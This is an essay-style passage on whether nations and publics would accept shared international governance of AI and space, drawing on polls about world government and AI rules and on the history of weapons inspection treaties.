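In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford proposes political institutions to prevent the war and tyranny that Deudney fears among space colonies. He would start with a stronger UN or a new World Space Agency and eventually move to federal government on Earth and between planets. A federation could settle disputes between colonies, but it would have to exist before they became strong enough to refuse it.

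### Rules for people who don't trust one another

The futurist David Wood asks for much less affection than Sagan does. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, published on his blog dw2 in July 2026, he argues that good institutions let strangers work together, even those who distrust or dislike each other. Courts, markets and scientific norms do this every day. "Technoprogressive" is his word for the view that technology expands what people can do and institutions determine whether they do it safely and fairly.

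Wood offers a checklist for judging any institution or technology. Decision makers should state their assumptions and forecasts in advance, then compare them with what happens. They should disclose conflicts of interest and protect whistleblowers. They should prefer steps that can be stopped or reversed, and demand very strong evidence before accepting an irreversible concentration of power. A regulator that followed the list might let SpaceX add satellites only after checking the collision record of those already in orbit, whereas the FCC's deadlines push the company to launch faster.

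Wood expects powerful governments and companies to resist, and hopes that more and more people will adopt his commitments. Elsewhere on the blog, he calls for a growing number of people worldwide to campaign for the governance of advanced AI. In his account, cooperation needs public pressure on rivals as well as rules, but it doesn't need rivals to trust each other.

Immanuel Kant made a similar claim in 1795, when he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. But Kant's devils would have courts and police, while countries have no authority above them to enforce their promises. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI starts from this problem in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He warns that competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did with the rise of farming. He names three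 conditions that could in principle prevent this, none of which is a change in people's attitudes: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If defence had such an advantage, for example, a country that fell behind in AI could still protect itself and would have less reason to race.

### The case for staying different

Defenders of national self-government object to all these proposals because limits on AI would leave people with less money, fewer jobs and perhaps fewer medical advances, and people accept sacrifices most readily from a government they regard as their own. The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony argues in *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018) that loyalty within nations makes such sacrifices possible, and that independent nations can test different ideas of how to live, while a universal order would have to impose one.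 This is a strong argument against a planetary body that answers to no government, but a much weaker one against treaties, which nations can sign for their own reasons.

Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, rejects nationalism and favours nearly open borders, but also wants many separate governments. Governments learn from one another, and he thinks the Western example helped end communism in Eastern Europe. If a world government had a 1 percent chance each year of falling to a dictator, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. (His article gives 37 percent, which is the chance that this would not happen.) He thinks agreements among a few major powers can solve most global problems. This approach may suit AI, since only a few countries can build the most advanced systems, though more will be able to as training gets cheaper.

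Nielsen complains that forecasters often build shared values into their scenarios without stating them. A 2010 Rockefeller Foundation study, for example, sorted possible futures by how closely the world's politics and economies were aligned and how well societies could adapt. One of its four futures, "Lock Step", combined strong alignment with weak adaptation. Agreement alone isn't enough, because people can agree on a bad policy and then find it hard to change.

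Hanson is the most sceptical of these writers. He opens an April 2025 post, *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by saying that futurists have dreamed all his life of humanity coming together to decide its fate. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he argues that this is something to fear. He says that talk, travel and trade are merging the world's cultures into one, which is becoming more moralistic and worse at adapting, and that governments are growing larger and more capable. If both trends continue, he expects a world government that can suppress dissent and stop anyone from settling other stars. He suspects that something similar may explain why astronomers see no other civilisations.

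One of Hanson's readers doubted that a restrictive world government could last for the half a billion years that Hanson thinks the Earth has left for advanced life. The doubt is reasonable, because a government would need an annual risk of collapse no higher than about 1 in 700 million to have an even chance of lasting that long. But such a government could do great harm in a few centuries, so Hanson's warning doesn't depend on its lasting half a billion years.

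In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, Hanson suggests that a culture might stay healthy by pursuing a goal its people hold sacred, such as having a million people live in space. About half the respondents to his poll chose this as the most promising of four options, as did the eight AI models he asked, though neither group has much authority on the question. The Generalist's *Modern meditations* reports that he compares such a goal to pyramids and temples, which also gave people something visible to work on together. He now thinks competent government is the missing piece. His worry about a single world culture is a reason to prefer agreements between societies that remain different, such as the Outer Space Treaty.

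### Planetary nationalism

Thinking about the planet as a whole can also make a government want to dominate it. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris call this "planetary nationalism". They compare the US Space Force's aim of superiority in orbit with the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States warned European powers against intervening in the Western Hemisphere. They also quote Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's far-right National Rally, who called borders "the environment's greatest ally".

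In 1962 President Kennedy presented the American space programme as a venture for all humanity, whereas current American space officials deny that space is a commons or the common heritage of mankind. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris accept that Kennedy may only have been competing with Moscow for other countries' support, but they still think his language made shared institutions easier to imagine. That seems plausible, though the 1967 Outer Space Treaty also served American interests, and the same language today would not persuade a government that expects to win.

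Inventors have also gained power relative to politicians. After Hiroshima, Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and by one account Truman asked an official never to bring Oppenheimer back. Elon Musk, by contrast, has money, rockets and political allies of his own. A change of outlook among a few such people could matter more than one among millions of voters, and it could help or hinder cooperation. Musk talks about the future of the species more than most politicians do, yet he has allied himself with a movement that opposes global institutions such as the Paris Agreement.

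Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, writes that countries acting alone on climate change may still move in the same direction by building clean energy. Racing alone towards superintelligence would not have that effect, because each country's progress makes the others less safe. Even on climate, countries' interests can differ. According to a 2020 Russian government plan, warming could turn vast areas of the country into farmland, so Russian officials can understand the climate well and still see an advantage in letting it change.

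## Is there evidence that people and states would accept it?

Majorities in most countries tell pollsters they would accept much stronger international institutions, though support is weak in the United States and several other rich democracies. Governments have been more cautious. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council admit chemical weapons inspectors, but none now allows foreign inspection of its nuclear arsenal. The evidence on joint governance is indirect, because pollsters have asked about AI, the UN and world government separately and hardly at all about sharing fusion or space.

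### Identity and cooperation

Nancy Buchan of the University of South Carolina and her colleagues used real money to test whether people who identify with the world cooperate more. They recruited about 1,100 people in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person received 10 tokens and could keep them or put them in a local or world account.

The researchers doubled every token put into the local account and split it among four people from the same area, so the giver got back half a token. They tripled every token put into the world account and split it among those four and eight people abroad, so the giver got back a quarter of a token. A selfish player would keep everything. Someone who cared only about the local group would choose the local account, because each token given returned two to the four of them, compared with one from the world account. The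 world account was best for all 12 people together, returning three tokens for each one given.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, by Buchan's team, reports that people who said they felt attached to the world as a whole gave more to the world account, even after allowing for how much they expected others to give. These feelings were not randomly assigned, so generous people may simply be more likely to say that they identify with the world. The team later compared the two explanations and found that identity fitted its data better than general generosity. The link was also stronger in less globalised countries. However, the players risked only a few dollars among 12 strangers, and faced no danger that a rival would use their contributions to build a weapon.

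The share of people who see themselves as global citizens is hard to track over time. In 2016 GlobeScan polled more than 20,000 people in 18 countries for the BBC World Service. About 51 percent saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country, and 43 percent did not. It was the first majority since GlobeScan began asking in 2001. The figure was 73 percent in Nigeria and 71 percent in China, but only 30 percent in Germany, where it had fallen 13 points since 2009. In Peru it had risen 27 points in one year. People's identities probably don't change that fast, so some of the movement must come from the news or from how people understood the question.

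*Global Governance Survey 2023* (Charney, 2023) polled people in the G7 countries and the BRICS group of large emerging economies. The International Environment Forum's summary of the results from 4,800 people, *Wide support for effective global governance*, describes strong support for global governance among those who already see themselves as global citizens. This fits Buchan's result, though the survey measured opinions, not behaviour.

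### Does seeing Earth from space change people?

Research on the overview effect relies mostly on astronauts' own accounts. Ihle, Ritsher and Kanas surveyed 39 astronauts and cosmonauts in 2006, and all of them reported some positive change, most of all in their perceptions of Earth. In 2010 Suedfeld, Legkaia and Brcic analysed the interviews and memoirs of 125 space travellers and found that they spoke more about spirituality and concern for all people after their flights. Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who stayed on the ground. Astronauts also know what the public expects them to say, which may influence their accounts.

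Researchers can run proper experiments with virtual reality because they can decide who sees the Earth from above. Quesnel and Riecke (2018) showed 16 volunteers views of the planet through a headset, and seven got goose bumps. Van Limpt-Broers, Postma and Louwerse (2020) took Dutch schoolchildren on a virtual space flight and reported that the children showed signs of the overview effect and learned more about the Earth.

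These trials measured participants' feelings and knowledge around the time of the experience, but didn't check months later whether they gave more to foreigners or voted differently. A useful trial would show a few hundred adults either the virtual flight or an equally exciting film about something else, then have them play a version of Buchan's game six months later. So far, the evidence supports a strong feeling during the experience but not a lasting change in behaviour.

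### A stronger UN or a world government

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports the largest experiment on public support for world government. Between 2017 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries and described the idea differently to randomly chosen groups. When they gave no details, 52 percent were against it. Support was 67 percent when they described it as democratic, 66 percent when they limited it to global issues such as climate change and peace, and 69 percent when they did both. These averages count every country equally. When countries are weighted by population, even the version without details has 58 percent support, largely because of China and India.

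In September 2025, the polling company Nira Data asked 117,000 people in 101 countries whether they would support a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) reports that 40 percent were in favour, 27 percent were against and 33 percent chose neither. Democracy Without Borders, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for such a parliament.

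| Country | Support for a democratic world government limited to global issues, 2018–2021 | World parliament, 2025: for | Against | Neither | Share in favour among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80% | 47% | 31% | 22% | 60% |
| China | 71% | 37% | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| France | 67% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| Britain | 64% | 25% | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Russia | 56% | 38% | 27% | 36% | 59% |
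| United States | 45% | 27% | 35% | 38% | 43% |

Ghassim and Pauli gave people no neutral option, which explains part of the gap between the two surveys. Even after leaving out the neutral answers, French and British support is about 20 points lower in the parliament survey. The wording may also explain some of the gap, because Ghassim and Pauli's promised that national governments would keep control of everything that was not a global issue, and the parliament question did not. Some people may also have changed their minds over time. The American results barely differ, which suggests that American reluctance is more settled.

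Support for a world parliament tends to be highest in countries where public opinion has the least influence on government. All 16 countries where opponents outnumber supporters are democracies. Above-average earners opposed it by 48 percent to 29 percent, and they usually have more political influence than poorer people. Online samples leave out many poor and rural people in countries with limited internet access, and respondents under authoritarian governments may be careful about what they say.

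Changing the existing UN would be a smaller step. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera ran a conjoint experiment with 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary UNs whose features varied at random, which let them estimate how much each feature mattered. The least popular option in every country was to make decisions binding only on members that chose to accept them. Most UN decisions outside the Security Council work this way today.

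People were less willing to give up their own country's privileges. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their countries' vetoes in the Security Council, while those in the other three countries disliked those vetoes. Both groups liked the idea of giving vetoes to more countries. That would please people in more countries but make it even harder to act against a powerful country that broke an AI agreement.

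People who like the idea of a world parliament may not feel much urgency about it either. Ghassim found in *Perceptions of a global democratic deficit* that most people in 17 countries didn't see today's global governance as seriously undemocratic.

### International rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared proposals that aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Safety mattered most to respondents. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation, while international proposals were only about 3 points more likely to be chosen than national ones.

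Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. China and the United States are the two countries whose agreement matters most. Yet 71 percent of Chinese people surveyed in 2016 called themselves global citizens, which suggests that identifying with the world doesn't automatically lead people to support world rules. Respondents generally wanted international rules more for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so a government that chose national rules would not face much public anger.

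The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters from online panels. About 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it. On international standards, 55 percent supported coordinating with allies, but not with China, and 26 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 49 percent supported it. The institute argues for stronger oversight, but it published the survey's full wording.

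A majority of Americans also consider their country's leadership in AI crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Yet Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans who rated dominance in AI as very important still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, international scientific organisations were also among respondents' top choices to decide how the most advanced AI should develop, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proved safe. A president could therefore win support for either racing or cooperating, depending on which of these views the campaign appealed to.

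The survey question closest to one about a superintelligence treaty is about weapons. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent a year earlier. But people may accept particular military uses when asked about each one separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), based on 9,000 people in nine countries, describes public opinion as "conditionally permissive". Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, perhaps because they feared facing an enemy who had it.

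The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 69 percent of Americans thought it essential for their country to remain a world leader in space. This suggests that the public would want the United States to lead any joint project, but it doesn't rule out cooperation, since the country led the International Space Station.

### From approval to votes, money and treaties

Poll answers can change a great deal depending on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning local data centres, wording the ban identically each time. Support was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38 percent when it was data centres with safety requirements. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals left out cost, foreign inspectors and whether rivals would join, any of which could move opinion by more than the 3-point gap between national and international rules.

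Public support for shared governance can fall during a referendum campaign, when voters hear arguments about jobs, immigration and national identity. In late 2004, about 70 percent of people in France and the Netherlands told the EU's Eurobarometer survey that they supported a European constitution. The following year, 55 percent of French voters and 62 percent of Dutch voters rejected the actual text. By then they had heard months of such arguments, and some also wanted to punish their governments.

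Public approval isn't enough in the United States either, because the Senate can reject a treaty. In a June 1999 poll, 82 percent of respondents supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which allows inspections after a suspected explosion. That October, the Senate rejected it, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against. The treaty's supporters cared less about it than its opponents did, and few senators expected to lose their seats over it.

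States have shown a similar reluctance to pay. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion by the UN's count. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million in stages, on conditions that included a smaller American share of future budgets. Inspection costs little by comparison. The IAEA spends very roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on checking nuclear material.

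People seem to answer pollsters honestly. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) tested support for a global climate plan that would cost the United States and four Western European countries money. One group saw a list of policies that included the plan, another saw the same list without it, and each person said only how many of the policies they supported. This let people keep their view of the plan private, yet support was no lower than when they were asked directly. Six in ten also preferred a political programme that included the plan. Politicians still rarely propose such schemes. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), a YouGov poll for the campaign group, found that 73 percent of people in Britain wanted to halt the rapid development of superintelligence. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, noted that the public wanted much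 stricter rules than the government did.

Public support for joining an international body can also grow. In 1986, 24 percent of Swiss voters supported joining the UN, and in 2002 about 55 percent did. That is a fast change in public opinion on such a question, but 16 years is probably too long to wait for rules on superintelligence.

### Who has let inspectors in?

Governments have accepted intrusive inspection more often than a sceptic might expect, but the most powerful ones have usually excluded their most valuable weapons from it.

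| Arrangement | In force | Members | Who must admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA safeguards | 1970 | About 190 | Countries without nuclear weapons |
| Additional Protocol to IAEA safeguards | From 1997 | More than 140 | Members, sometimes at undeclared sites and at short notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | Every member |
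| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011 to 2026 | United States and Russia | Both, at missile, submarine and bomber bases |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept IAEA inspections. Each has volunteered a list of civilian sites, and the agency inspects a few of them. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, partly because West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who visited only declared sites. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

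The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states would accept shared governance. Its rules are the same for every member, and no country has a veto in the organisation that enforces it. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of them. American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty because it restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The US Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

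The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but limited what it accepted. Under the treaty, any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. No member has ever demanded a surprise inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. In 2018, members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let inspectors name whoever was responsible for such attacks in Syria.

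Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than AI would be, since armies had better weapons and soldiers had protective suits. Biology may be a closer comparison, because it also has both civilian and military uses and its laboratories also hold valuable commercial secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of talks, arguing that it would expose military and business secrets without catching cheats.

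New START went further than either convention because it let rivals inspect weapons that were ready for use. American and Russian teams made 328 inspections, continuing after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and inspections were still suspended when the treaty expired in February 2026.

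Major powers have given up vetoes even less often. No permanent member of the Security Council has renounced its veto, though France and Britain last used theirs in 1989, and France has proposed since 2013 that all five voluntarily refrain from using it when mass atrocities are under way. European countries have gone furthest. Under an agreement that took effect in 1987, France, West Germany and Britain agreed that other members could outvote them on many rules for the common market. These countries traded heavily with one another and, unlike the United States and China, no longer feared war among themselves.

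When the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, the United States accepted binding rulings that the losing country could not block. It later decided that the appeal judges had exceeded their powers. Appointing new judges required every member's consent, which the United States refused to give from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A single country could stop an AI inspectorate in the same way if its director needed unanimous approval.
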